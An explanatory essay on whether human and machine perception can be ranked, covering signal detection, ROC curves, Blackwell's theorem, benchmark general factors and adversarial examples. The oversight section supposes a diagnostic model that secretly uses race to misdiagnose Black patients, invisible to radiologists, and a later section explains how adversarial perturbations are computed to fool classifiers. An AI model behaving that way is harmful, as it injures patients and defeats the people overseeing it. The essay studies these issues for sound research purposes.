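# Can human and machine perception be ranked, and what follows for overseeing AI?

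## What is being compared when a person and a model look at the same thing?

Research on human and machine perception compares how well people and AI systems pick things out in images, sounds and text. It usually ranks a system as below, at or above "human level" on a task. Two results about images are hard to fit into one such ranking. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained ordinary image-recognition models to identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which clinical experts cannot do from the same image. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight much larger and more general models counting questions that ordinary adults had answered correctly, and no model solved more than 27.5% of them, even with three tries at each.

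The two results concern different machines, so they do not yet show that a single model can beat people at one task and lose to them at another. They do raise the question of whether being "better at detecting X" lets us rank perceivers at all, where a perceiver is any person or system that takes in an input and reports something about it. One perceiver may be better than another only for one X, one batch of images and one way of scoring. In a general ranking, a higher perceiver would see everything that those below it see, and more. To find out which kind of advantage a result shows, we have to look at what each perceiver receives, what it reports, and who scores the answers.

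### From pixels to an answer

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high holds three million of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. An image classifier, the kind of model that Banerjee and colleagues used, passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The early layers slide small filters across the image and respond to edges and textures. Later layers combine those responses until a few hundred numbers describe the whole picture. The last layer uses these numbers to compute a score z_k for each label k on a fixed list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, giving label k the value e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j.

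Training sets the filters. The network processes an image whose label is known, and the training program measures how much probability the network gave the correct label, then adjusts every filter slightly to raise that probability. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it can end up using a pattern that no radiologist has a name for.

The models that Su and colleagues tested are multimodal, meaning that they take images and text together and reply in words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built a version whose parts are easy to tell apart. An encoder converts small patches of the image into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what each patch contains. A small network called a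 projector converts each vector into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then treats the patches as if they were words placed before the question, and writes its answer piece by piece. The encoder has about 400 million adjustable numbers, the projector 50 million, and the language model, which had no native vision, 743 billion.

Because so much of the model is devoted to language, it may answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. Lee and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions with and without the pictures. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions about images, their system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them, while guessing would score 12.2%. The pictures therefore added only 14.5 points. On a related test, pictures raised the accounting score from 36.7% to 56.7%, because the images held data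 that the questions did not repeat, but they did not improve the art score.

The model also doesn't always receive the image that the user sent. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models process pictures in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and shrink any picture above a size limit. On the recent models, a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 2,576 by 1,449, which leaves about 45% of the pixels. On models with the lower limit, a scan of an A4 page shrinks from 1,075 by 1,520 pixels to 924 by 1,307, in an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*. OpenAI's guide says that developers can choose the setting. GPT-6 Astra receives nearly any picture at full size on "original", and a version that fits within 512 by 512 pixels on "low". Two tests of the same model on the same photograph can therefore give it quite different inputs.

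A person looking at that photograph takes in different information. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, notes that human vision is sharp and coloured at the fovea, the centre of the retina, but blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edges, whereas a digital image may be equally sharp all over. People compensate by moving their eyes, building up the scene from a series of pauses, or fixations, that each last roughly a quarter of a second. Half a second of viewing is therefore a very different test for a person than a minute. A classifier does the same computation however long the image is shown, though a multimodal model that reasons in text before answering can also use extra time. Firestone also points out that some changes to an image file are too small to alter a single bit on an ordinary eight-bit display, so they never reach the viewer's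 eye.

People also bring a lifetime of experience to the task. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* compares a driver with an algorithm trained to spot pedestrians. The algorithm can tell a pedestrian from a street sign, but nobody can expect it to read the sign. The driver gets tired, unlike the algorithm, and she cannot set aside what she knows about how pedestrians behave.

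### Hits, misses and thresholds

Suppose that a perceiver, human or machine, judges 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. The counts below are invented.

| | Says "fracture" | Says "no fracture" |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture present (100) | 80 hits | 20 misses |
| No fracture (900) | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections |

The hit rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. A perceiver who said "no fracture" every time, without opening any files, would score 90%.

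The counts also depend on a threshold, the level of suspicion at which the perceiver says "yes". If this perceiver became more cautious about missing fractures, it might score 95 hits and 270 false alarms. Accuracy would fall to 72.5% even though its eyesight had not changed, and a hospital might well prefer the new threshold. A classifier's threshold is an explicit number, which Banerjee and colleagues set at the default of 0.5 because they saw no clear reason to choose another. A person's threshold is a habit, shaped by training and by the consequences of their last mistake.

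Researchers separate the ability to detect a fracture from the readiness to report one by varying the threshold for a "yes" and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each setting. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist who answers only "yes" or "no" supplies a single point rather than a curve, which makes the comparison with a model awkward.

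We can calculate these figures only if we know which X-rays really show a fracture. The correct answer, established independently of the perceivers being compared, is called the ground truth. In practice it often comes from human labels, which are cheap and, for a question like "is this a cat?", hard to improve on. For a fracture, a hospital may have nothing better to go on than the agreement of several radiologists.

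If people's answers define the truth, however, no model can score as seeing more than people do, because any answer that differs from theirs is marked wrong. The counting questions have nearly the same limitation. Su and colleagues admitted a question only if three adults, working separately and with a limit of 60 seconds, all gave the verified answer. This rule excluded any question that models could answer but people could not. They then removed questions that models already found easy. The method is a sensible way to look for things that models miss, but it cannot show whether people or models perceive better overall. Su and colleagues say that the scores describe the questions they kept, not how often models err in daily life.

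The X-ray study used patients' self-reported race as its ground truth. Banerjee and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one. If radiologists had supplied the labels by looking at the films, the labels would have been guesses, and the study could not have produced its finding.

### Performance and competence

A score records performance, which is what a perceiver did on particular inputs under particular conditions. Competence is the underlying knowledge or capacity, which those conditions may have hidden. Firestone takes the distinction from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it, and illustrates it with examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats unsupported. They may therefore drop toys because their hands are clumsy,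 not because they are ignorant of gravity. A chimpanzee cannot speak English, but that might only be because its vocal tract is the wrong shape, so researchers raised one among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words but never acquired the grammar, which made a real difference in competence between chimpanzees and humans seem more likely.

The counting failures have not been checked as thoroughly. The adults could zoom in on the original image, while some of the models received a resized one. Su and colleagues add that a wrong answer may come from misreading the question, faulty reasoning, the format of the reply, or an error by the language model that marked it. They measured a gap in performance, but how much of it is due to vision remains open.

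Comparisons can be unfair in more than one direction. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work showing that a task's incidental demands can hide a model's abilities. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. The first of three case studies in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows human bias affecting the interpretation of results.

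The distinction is less sharp for machines, because researchers can always train them a little more. Lee and colleagues took their finished system and trained only the projector on 1,000 further examples of visual correspondence, the task of matching a point in one picture to the same point in another. On a separate test of that skill, the score rose from 26.2% to 56.4%. The encoder and the language model had not changed, so the encoder must have been passing on the necessary information all along. It seems fair to say either that the extra training removed an obstacle or that it taught a skill. After all, we say that medical school teaches students to read X-rays, not that it removes a constraint on an ability they already had. It is safer to report the score with the conditions that produced it, including the training, and to say that a system "could not" do a task only after somebody has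 varied those conditions.

### What an overseer can see

These distinctions matter when one perceiver has to check another. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully judge unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) mean supervision through labels, reward signals or critiques that stays reliable after models reach human level. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares this with an older definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which stresses making good use of limited human attention. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, which already ranks the two. The overseer may be a person, a model, or a combination of both.

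Overseers can judge an output only against what they can perceive. Banerjee and colleagues imagine a diagnostic model that secretly uses race to misdiagnose every Black patient. They call human oversight "of limited use" here because a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice. A hospital could still find the pattern by comparing the model's errors with its patients' records, which contain information the radiologist cannot see in the images. A model acting as overseer has different perceptual gaps. OpenAI's guide says its models may get rotated text, exact positions and counts wrong, and Anthropic tells developers not to use Claude without human oversight for tasks that need perfect precision.

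For any given signal, then, and any given pair of a human group and a model, there are four possibilities.

| | The model perceives it | The model does not |
|---|---|---|
| People perceive it | Both: a word in large, clear print | Only people: the number of objects in some crowded pictures |
| People do not | Only the model: self-reported race in an X-ray | Neither: the colour of a coat in a black-and-white photograph |

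In this table, "perceives" only means that, under stated conditions, the perceiver says "yes" more often when the signal is present than when it is absent, so its hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. A signal in the lower left cell is called a human-imperceptible signal. The lower right cell holds two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. Some, like the colour of the coat, is not in the photograph. Other information may be in the file, but no person or model can read it yet. Race in X-rays would have seemed to belong in this cell until somebody trained a model to look for it.

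If people and a model could be ranked on a single scale, either the upper right or the lower left cell would be empty for that pair. A crude test can therefore mislead by putting something in the wrong cell. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied audio clips that a speech-recognition program accepts as commands but people hear as noise. In earlier work, no listener could write down the words, which put the clips under "only the model". The paper's five experiments, with 100 people in each, used less demanding tasks. Listeners could tell which of two clips contained English when the other was the same clip played backwards. They could also supply the last word of a familiar phrase that the clip had begun, and answer simple sums. These results move the clips into the cell for both, but they are weak evidence about current speech models because the program was an older design,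 not a neural network.

Researchers could ask radiologists the same kind of question by showing them two X-rays and asking which patient had reported being Black. If the radiologists failed at this too, there would be stronger evidence that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

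## When is one perceiver better than another for every purpose?

Even if the "only people" cell in that table were empty for some model, so that it could perceive every signal people can, the model might not be better than people for every purpose. Perceiving a signal, in the table's sense, only means beating chance. A model that detects 12% of fractures with a false-alarm rate of 10% meets that standard, but no hospital would replace a radiologist with it. To rank two perceivers, we have to compare how well they perform, and at several levels each can outperform the other in some cases.

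The most familiar level of comparison is the task. A perceiver's competence profile is how well it does on each kind of case, rather than one overall score. One perceiver dominates another if it is at least as good on every case or purpose considered, and better on some. If neither dominates, the two are incomparable. For example, if a person counts objects better than a model but the model is better at identifying race from X-rays, the two are incomparable over those tasks, even though each task has a clear winner.

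A ranking can also fail within one task, because different errors have different consequences. A bank that screens banknotes loses money when it accepts a fake and annoys a customer when it refuses a genuine note. Two machines may make the same number of errors but different kinds.

Two perceivers that detect the same kinds of things may still miss different cases. For example, two radiologists may each find 90 of 100 fractures, while one misses ten broken wrists and the other misses ten broken ribs. A sports clinic that sees mostly wrist injuries should hire the radiologist who misses ribs, but it can't identify her from the 90% detection rate because both radiologists have the same rate.

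A perceiver's accuracy is an average over the inputs it receives, so it can change when someone chooses those inputs. Imagine a passport scanner that is always wrong about passports with one type of laminate, found on 1% of passports, and right about all others. The laminate is a blind spot, a kind of case on which a perceiver reliably fails. A second scanner is right 95% of the time on every type of laminate. Among ordinary travellers, the first scanner makes one error per hundred passports and the second makes five. Once forgers learn about the laminate and use nothing else, the first scanner catches none of their passports and the second catches 95%.

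Costs are the best place to start, because there the question has an exact answer.

### Two detectors that both score 75%

Detector A catches half of all fakes and never raises a false alarm. Detector B catches every fake but also flags half of the genuine items. On a set of 100 fakes and 100 genuine items, A misses 50 fakes and B raises 50 false alarms, so each is right about 150 of the 200 items, or 75%.

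Now suppose one of the two errors is worse than the other. The user can ignore her detector and flag everything or nothing if that leads to a smaller loss. The table gives the total loss for the 200 items.

| Cost of a miss / of a false alarm | Follow A | Follow B | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 / 1 | 500 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 / 10 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

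When a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, B's owner follows its output and loses 50. A's owner does best to flag everything, which requires no detector, and loses 100. When a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, A is better. Its owner loses 50, while B's owner does best to flag nothing and loses 100. An airport looking for bombs would buy B, and an auction house that wants to avoid insulting its sellers might buy A.

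In this example, B is better when a miss costs more than a false alarm, and A is better when it costs less. Changing the mix of items has the same effect as changing the costs. Suppose that only 100 items in 10,000 are fake and that both errors cost 1. A misses 50 fakes, which costs its owner 50. B flags 4,950 genuine items, so its owner does better to ignore it and flag nothing, which costs 100 because all the fakes are missed. A is now clearly better, although the two detectors tied in the top row of the table with the same costs.

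### Blackwell's theorem

When is one source of information at least as useful as another, whatever is at stake? The statistician David Blackwell answered this in papers of 1951 and 1953. He proved that a source P is at least as useful as a source Q for every decision exactly when somebody could produce Q by adding noise to P. In symbols, there must be a K such that, for every state i and every report y,

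Q_i(y) = Σ_x P_i(x)K(x,y).

Here i is the true state of the world, such as "fake" or "genuine". P_i(x) is the probability that P gives report x when the state is i, and Q_i(y) is the probability that Q gives report y in the same state. The noise is described by K(x,y), the probability of passing on report y after receiving report x. For each x, these probabilities add up to one over all y. Σ_x sums over every report x that could have been passed on as y. K has no subscript i because the noise may depend on the report but must not depend on the true state. The noise can therefore destroy information about the state but never add any.

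Suppose a clerk relays B's reports but reverses one in ten at random. B flags every fake, so the clerk flags 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 90% of them. B flags half of the genuine items, and so does the clerk, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. By the theorem, B is at least as useful as the clerk for every decision. Economists call the ranking this test produces the Blackwell order.

One half of the proof is easy. Someone who has P can draw a report y at random according to K, then do whatever Q's owner would do on receiving y. In every state her results will match those of Q's owner on average, so P is at least as useful to her as Q, and she may do better by using P's report directly. In practice, an organisation can deliberately degrade a rich monitoring log, but a poorer log need not support every policy that the rich one does (Liu, 2026, *Blackwell Boundaries*).

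To prove the other half, suppose that no K turns P into Q. Consider all the sources that can be made by adding noise to P. A random mixture of two such sources is another such source, so together they form a solid shape without dents, and Q lies outside it. A flat surface can always separate such a shape from a point outside it. The equation of that surface gives a number w_i(y) for each state i and report y, chosen so that the sum of w_i(y)Q_i(y) over all states and reports is larger than the same sum for any source made from P. These numbers can serve as payoffs in a game where every state is equally likely and taking action y in state i has payoff w_i(y). Any rule for choosing actions based on P amounts to some K, so its average payoff is lower than that of taking action y whenever Q reports y. Q is therefore more useful than P for this decision, so if Q is not more useful for any decision,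 K must exist.

By this test, the two detectors are incomparable, because neither is a noisy version of the other. A never flags a genuine item, but B flags some genuine items and passes others. Anyone trying to reproduce A from B's reports would therefore have to stay silent after either report, and would miss the fakes that A catches. Reproducing B from A's reports fails too, because B flags every fake and A flags only some. Anyone trying it would have to flag everything, including the genuine items that B passes.

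Blackwell's order is demanding, and researchers have proposed weaker ones that rank more pairs because they consider fewer decisions. Blackwell's order has two matching descriptions, one in terms of usefulness and one in terms of the information that separates the two sources. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) prove that no strictly weaker order keeps both descriptions if people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence.

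The theorem also compares what perceivers report, which can contain less information than what they perceive. A radiologist's "yes" or "no" is a noisy version of their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, so a study that takes one word from people and a probability from the model puts the people at a disadvantage however well they read the images.

### Comparing the curves

When there are only two states, the theorem can be stated with ROC curves. P is at least as useful as Q for every decision exactly when P's curve is nowhere below Q's. Each curve must include the points a user can reach by choosing at random between two settings, which lie on the straight line between those settings' points.

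For a yes-or-no decision, how well the user does depends only on her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. If P's curve is nowhere below Q's, P gives her at least as many hits as Q at any false-alarm rate. If Q's curve rises above P's somewhere, Q is better for some relative weighting of misses and false alarms. The same test works for decisions with more options. With two states, a belief is a single number, the probability p that the item is fake. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a source that does at least as well on decisions of the form "act if p is above t", for every threshold t, does at least as well on every decision.

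A's curve starts at a hit rate of 50% with no false alarms and runs straight to the top right corner. B's runs straight from the origin to a hit rate of 100% at a false-alarm rate of 50%, then along the top to the same corner. The curves cross where the hit rate is two thirds and the false-alarm rate is one third. The area under each curve is 0.75, so the detectors tie on this popular measure, as they did on accuracy.

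Other scores have the same weakness. Hegeman and colleagues describe two imaginary systems for spotting cancerous blood cells. The first gives a third of the cells a probability of either 0% or 100% of being cancerous, and the rest 50%. The second gives every cell either 21% or 79%. Both are perfectly calibrated, so 79% of the cells given a probability of 79%, for example, are cancerous. They also tie on resolution, a standard measure of how well forecasts separate the two kinds of cell. But the first system is worth more (0.292 against 0.269) if doctors intervene whenever the probability exceeds 25%, while the second is worth more (0.144 against 0.083) if they intervene only above 50%.

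One perceiver does sometimes dominate another in practice. Hegeman and colleagues asked 300 novices to judge the probability that pictured white blood cells were cancerous, and compared their answers with those of a neural network that was right about 94% of the time. The novices were right about 70% of the time at first. After the researchers corrected both for over- and underconfidence, the network's curve on their version of this test lay far above the novices', so the network was more useful whatever threshold a doctor might set. The researchers pooled the novices' answers and judged the result from a graph, without a statistical test. They also compared the network only with beginners. Three pathologists supplied the correct labels, so these images could not have shown the network to be better than those pathologists.

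The rule about curves fails once there are three states, as a pair of sources in Liu shows. With invented labels, the sources are two programs that inspect photographs, which may be genuine, edited by hand or generated by AI, and each reports "smooth" or "rough".

| Chance of reporting "smooth" | Genuine | Edited | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Program Q | 50% | 40% | 73.3% |

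For telling apart any two of these kinds, P's ROC curve is nowhere below Q's. But if the three kinds are equally common and the user only wants to know whether a photograph is genuine, P is useless to her. It reports "smooth" for half of the genuine photographs and also for half of the others, since 20% and 80% average 50%. Q reports "smooth" for about 57% of the others, so its report is at least slight evidence. P therefore does not dominate Q, even though it is at least as good at telling apart any two kinds. Liu proves that this remains true however many independent reports the user receives from each.

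Most perceptual questions have far more than three possible answers, so a series of pairwise wins for a model over people, or the reverse, is weaker evidence of dominance than it looks.

### How far dominance fails

A strict test can also exaggerate small differences. If one curve dips slightly below another, neither source dominates, but few users would notice. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, measure how far dominance fails with what they call the informativeness gap. It is the largest advantage in average payoff that one predictor has over another in any decision, with payoffs scaled so that no action's payoff differs by more than one between the two outcomes. If both predictors are calibrated, the gap of A over B is zero exactly when B is at least as useful as A for every decision.

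For calibrated predictors the gap of A over B has a simple formula,

gap = 2 × the maximum over t of [S_A(t) − S_B(t)],

where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and S(t) is the average amount by which the predictor's probabilities fall short of t, counting those above t as zero.

To apply it, we turn the detectors' reports into probabilities. If A sounds an alarm, the item is certainly fake, and if A is silent, the chance that it is fake is one in three. If B is silent, the item is certainly genuine, and if B sounds an alarm, the chance that it is fake is two in three. Each detector's report is conclusive for a quarter of the items. At t = 2/3, S is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 for A and 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 for B. The difference is 1/12, which makes the gap 1/6 in A's favour. At t = 1/3, the same calculation gives a gap of 1/6 in B's favour. The gap between a perfect detector and a useless one would be 1/2,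 so each of these detectors has, for some user, an advantage a third that large.

Feng and colleagues also measured the gap between real systems. They asked four language models for the probability of events such as rain on a given day or a rise in the price of Bitcoin, which gave 60 pairs of forecasters. One model rarely dominated another exactly, but in more than 80% of the pairs at least one of the two gaps was no larger than about 0.05, and in essentially all of them at least one was no larger than 0.1. Nearly 60% of the pairs had a clear winner at the 0.1 threshold, because the gap in the other direction was above it. In one rain forecast, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a gap of 0.215 over Qwen-Plus, and Qwen-Plus had a gap of 0.082 over Gemini. Two common scores had disagreed about which of these models was better.

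This result supports ranking, but it covers only four language models answering the same questions, and no people. The gap is also calculated as if users take each stated probability at face value, so some of it may reflect over- or underconfidence that a user could learn to correct.

The tolerance also needs care, because the largest possible gap shrinks when either fakes or genuine items are rare. A gap of 0.05 is small when the two are equally common. But if 1% of items are fake, even a perfect detector beats a useless one by only about 0.02. A tolerance of 0.05 would then treat the two detectors as interchangeable, which nobody watching for rare disasters would accept.

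### Incomparable is not the same as equal

A and B may not be equally good, even though they tie at 75%. Philosophers of value test whether two options are equal by asking if a small improvement to one would make it the better choice, a test that Ruth Chang's work on hard choices helped to make well known. Suppose that somebody can't say whether she would be better off as a lawyer or as a musician. If the two careers were exactly equal, any small bonus would decide the matter. But if she were offered an extra hundred dollars a year for practising law, she would probably be as torn as before, so the careers were not equal in the first place.

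Philosophers disagree about how such items are related. Some call them incomparable. Chang argues for a fourth relation, parity, alongside better, worse and equal. Others think "better" is too vague to settle such cases. We can leave this dispute aside for detectors, because dominance has an exact definition.

If A improved slightly, so that it caught 51% of fakes and still raised no false alarms, its accuracy would rise to 75.5%, above B's. It would also dominate the old A. But B would still be better for a user who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 10, following the improved A would give her a total harm of 490. She would still do better to ignore A and flag everything, for a total of 100, whereas with B the total would be 50. A and B were therefore not equal for every purpose, because if they had been, the improved A would be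 at least as good as B for every purpose.

However much A improves, some users should still prefer B as long as A misses any fakes. With a hit rate of 99%, A would be 99.5% accurate, but B would still be the better choice for anyone who considers one miss worse than 50 false alarms.

Two detectors with identical ROC curves are equally useful for every decision about whether an item is fake, as long as the user cannot tell in advance which items each will get wrong. Any real improvement to one of them then makes it the better detector.

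### The case for a single scale

We can still rank perceivers for a particular job. Once the job is specified, we can weight each error by how bad it is and how common that kind of case is. Each perceiver then has a lowest achievable average loss, and we can rank perceivers by that number. The airport is right that B is better for its purposes, but its ranking doesn't help the auction house, and the claim "B is better at detecting fakes" omits the purpose for which it is true. Sometimes nobody can supply the weights. Feng and colleagues start with the case of a company that must choose one model for many customers without knowing what each has at stake.

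A second argument rests on evidence that today's models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of test questions, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

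Researchers often summarise such patterns with principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. If this first component accounts for much of the variation and all its weights are positive, they call it a general factor. The idea goes back to Charles Spearman, who proposed in 1904 that a general intelligence, g, explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

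The factor's size depends on the tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which analyzed benchmarks created since 2023, found that the factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found 75%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40–60% as the typical figure for human mental tests. *CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on cognitive tasks and found 39%, along with a second dimension that was also larger than expected by chance.

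These figures somewhat overstate the general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), in which the first component explained 79.4% of the variance, warns that principal components absorb noise specific to single benchmarks as well as the ability that benchmarks share. Epoch AI adds that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Even a strong correlation allows many reversals in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that about 23% of pairs of models swap places between two benchmarks.

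There is convincing evidence that one number predicts a good deal about how a language model will compare with other language models, but this evidence does not put people on the same scale. Suppose that five models score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a counting test, and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a chemistry test. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all of the variation. If we add a person who scores 95 on counting and 30 on chemistry, she is better than every model at counting and worse than every model at chemistry, so she is incomparable with all five.

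These studies also have little to do with perception. Krakauer's five benchmarks test general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science through written questions. Epoch AI's analysis did include tests of vision, and two of them helped to define a smaller second component. Models that scored high on this component were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Most of the highest scorers were Claude models, hence the title. The component was only borderline significant, but it suggests that visual ability can vary separately from other abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* objects more generally that such an analysis is limited by the range of abilities it covers, and points out that one earlier study of language models found three factors while another found one.

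Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why the factor exists. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives success at apparently unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and benchmark scores rise together because developers work on all the abilities at once. Scores look much the same in both worlds. But in a deep world a high score is a reason to expect good performance on a kind of image that nobody trained the model to read, whereas in a contingent world it is only weak evidence of that. Krakauer makes a similar distinction between g as a statistical regularity and g as a cause. He also finds signs that the factor is weakening, since its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived. However, those figures come from eight and four models respectively, too few to confirm a trend.

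The last argument is that, whatever people and models can do today, a future system could in principle learn every discrimination that people make while keeping all of its own. Blackwell's theorem supports this reasoning. Anyone who has two sources can ignore one of them, and ignoring a report is a form of noise, so the two together are at least as useful as either alone. For a user who has both A and B, A's alarms identify half of the fakes and B's silences identify half of the genuine items, but she can't tell the remaining 50 fakes from the remaining 50 genuine items. She can flag all of these if misses are ten times worse than false alarms, and none if false alarms are ten times worse. Her loss is 50 either way, which matches the better detector in each case. Feng and colleagues call the least informative source that dominates two others their join, and this pair is the join of A and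 B.

Incomparability therefore depends on the particular perceivers and the time, and no law of information prevents a machine from dominating people. The same example shows why we might not notice when one does. If all errors are equally bad, the user of both detectors still makes 50 errors in 200 cases. That is 75% accuracy, the same as with either detector alone, although the combination dominates both. The improved A is 99.5% accurate but does not dominate B. Rising scores are therefore poor evidence that a system is approaching dominance over people.

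To dominate in practice as well as in principle, the system would have to receive everything that people receive, including what they learn by walking around an object or asking its owner. Its developers would have to add each human discrimination without weakening another, and its reports would have to convey the results. One decision for which people remain more useful is enough to refute a claim of dominance. Winning a finite list of tests cannot prove the claim unless there is some reason to think that the list covers every kind of case that matters.

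## Do adversarial examples show that models see less than people, or something different?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a perceiver get it wrong, often by a change that people do not notice. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled a panda. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, though people could see no difference.

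Such pictures refute any claim that these classifiers dominate people. They may also show that the classifiers simply see less than people do, but that depends on why the faint pattern works. There are two main explanations.

On one reading, the pattern exploits a defect. The classifier has learned rules that happen to work on ordinary photographs, and it behaves arbitrarily on anything slightly unusual. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda picture, compared such classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data". On the other reading, the classifier responds to patterns that do help to tell pandas from gibbons but that people do not use. The attack reverses those patterns without changing the features people use, such as the panda's ears. If this is right, the model and the person rely on different information in the same picture, and the attack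 shows only what happens when someone alters the information the model uses.

### How many tiny changes add up

A classifier's output depends on every number in the image. Researchers who have access to a network's filters can calculate, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would make a chosen wrong label more probable. They shift each number slightly in that direction, recalculate, and repeat. To keep the picture looking the same, they set a limit, usually written ε, on how far each number can move. If ε is 8/255, for example, no number can move more than eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. A picture altered to mislead one network often misleads others too, even if they have a different design, an effect researchers call transfer.

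A made-up example shows why such small moves can matter so much. Suppose each picture consists of 10,000 pixels of static and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. Each pixel has a mean of 0.03y and independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels keeps the mean at 0.03y but divides the standard deviation by 100, the square root of 10,000, reducing it to 0.01. The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the class about 99.9% of the time.

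Shifting every pixel by 0.06 against the label moves the average from 0.03y to −0.03y and cuts accuracy to about 0.1%. The shift is only 6% of the noise's standard deviation in each pixel, so if that standard deviation were 20 brightness steps, the shift would be 1.2 steps. Random changes of the same size would be harmless. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down by 0.06, the average would typically move by only 0.0006, because nearly all the changes would cancel out.

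Nothing is wrong with the classifier in this example, since averaging is the best possible use of these pixels and the pattern it relies on is real.

Suppose each picture also contains a large shape that a person can see. Its brightness is 2y, again with noise of standard deviation 1, and the attacker can shift that value by 0.06 too. The table compares a person who uses only the shape, a program that uses only the average, and a program that weights both to get the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures.

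| | Ordinary pictures | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the static | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Shape | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Best combination for ordinary pictures | 99.98% | 8% |

The last program uses the shape, as the person does, but the attack still defeats it because the static outweighs the shape. On ordinary pictures, the program makes about two errors in 10,000, while the person makes about 230. The program is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects no tampering, but it is a terrible choice otherwise, so neither it nor the person can be ranked above the other.

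### Useful features that a small change can reverse

The static is made up, so it cannot tell us what real classifiers use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, which defends the second reading. They define a feature f as any rule that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. For convenience they scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

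E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over all images and their labels. In words, the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

The second definition allows for an attacker who may add any change δ from a permitted set Δ(x), for example all changes below a certain size. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

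To be γ-robustly useful, a feature must still point to the correct label on average when an attacker picks the worst permitted change for each image. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. It predicts the label in unaltered images, but a permitted change can reverse the prediction.

In the invented pictures, the scaled average of the static is a useful feature, with ρ of about 0.95, but it is non-robust because the worst shift of 0.06 changes that value to −0.95. The shape is both useful, with ρ of about 0.89, and robustly useful, with γ of about 0.87.

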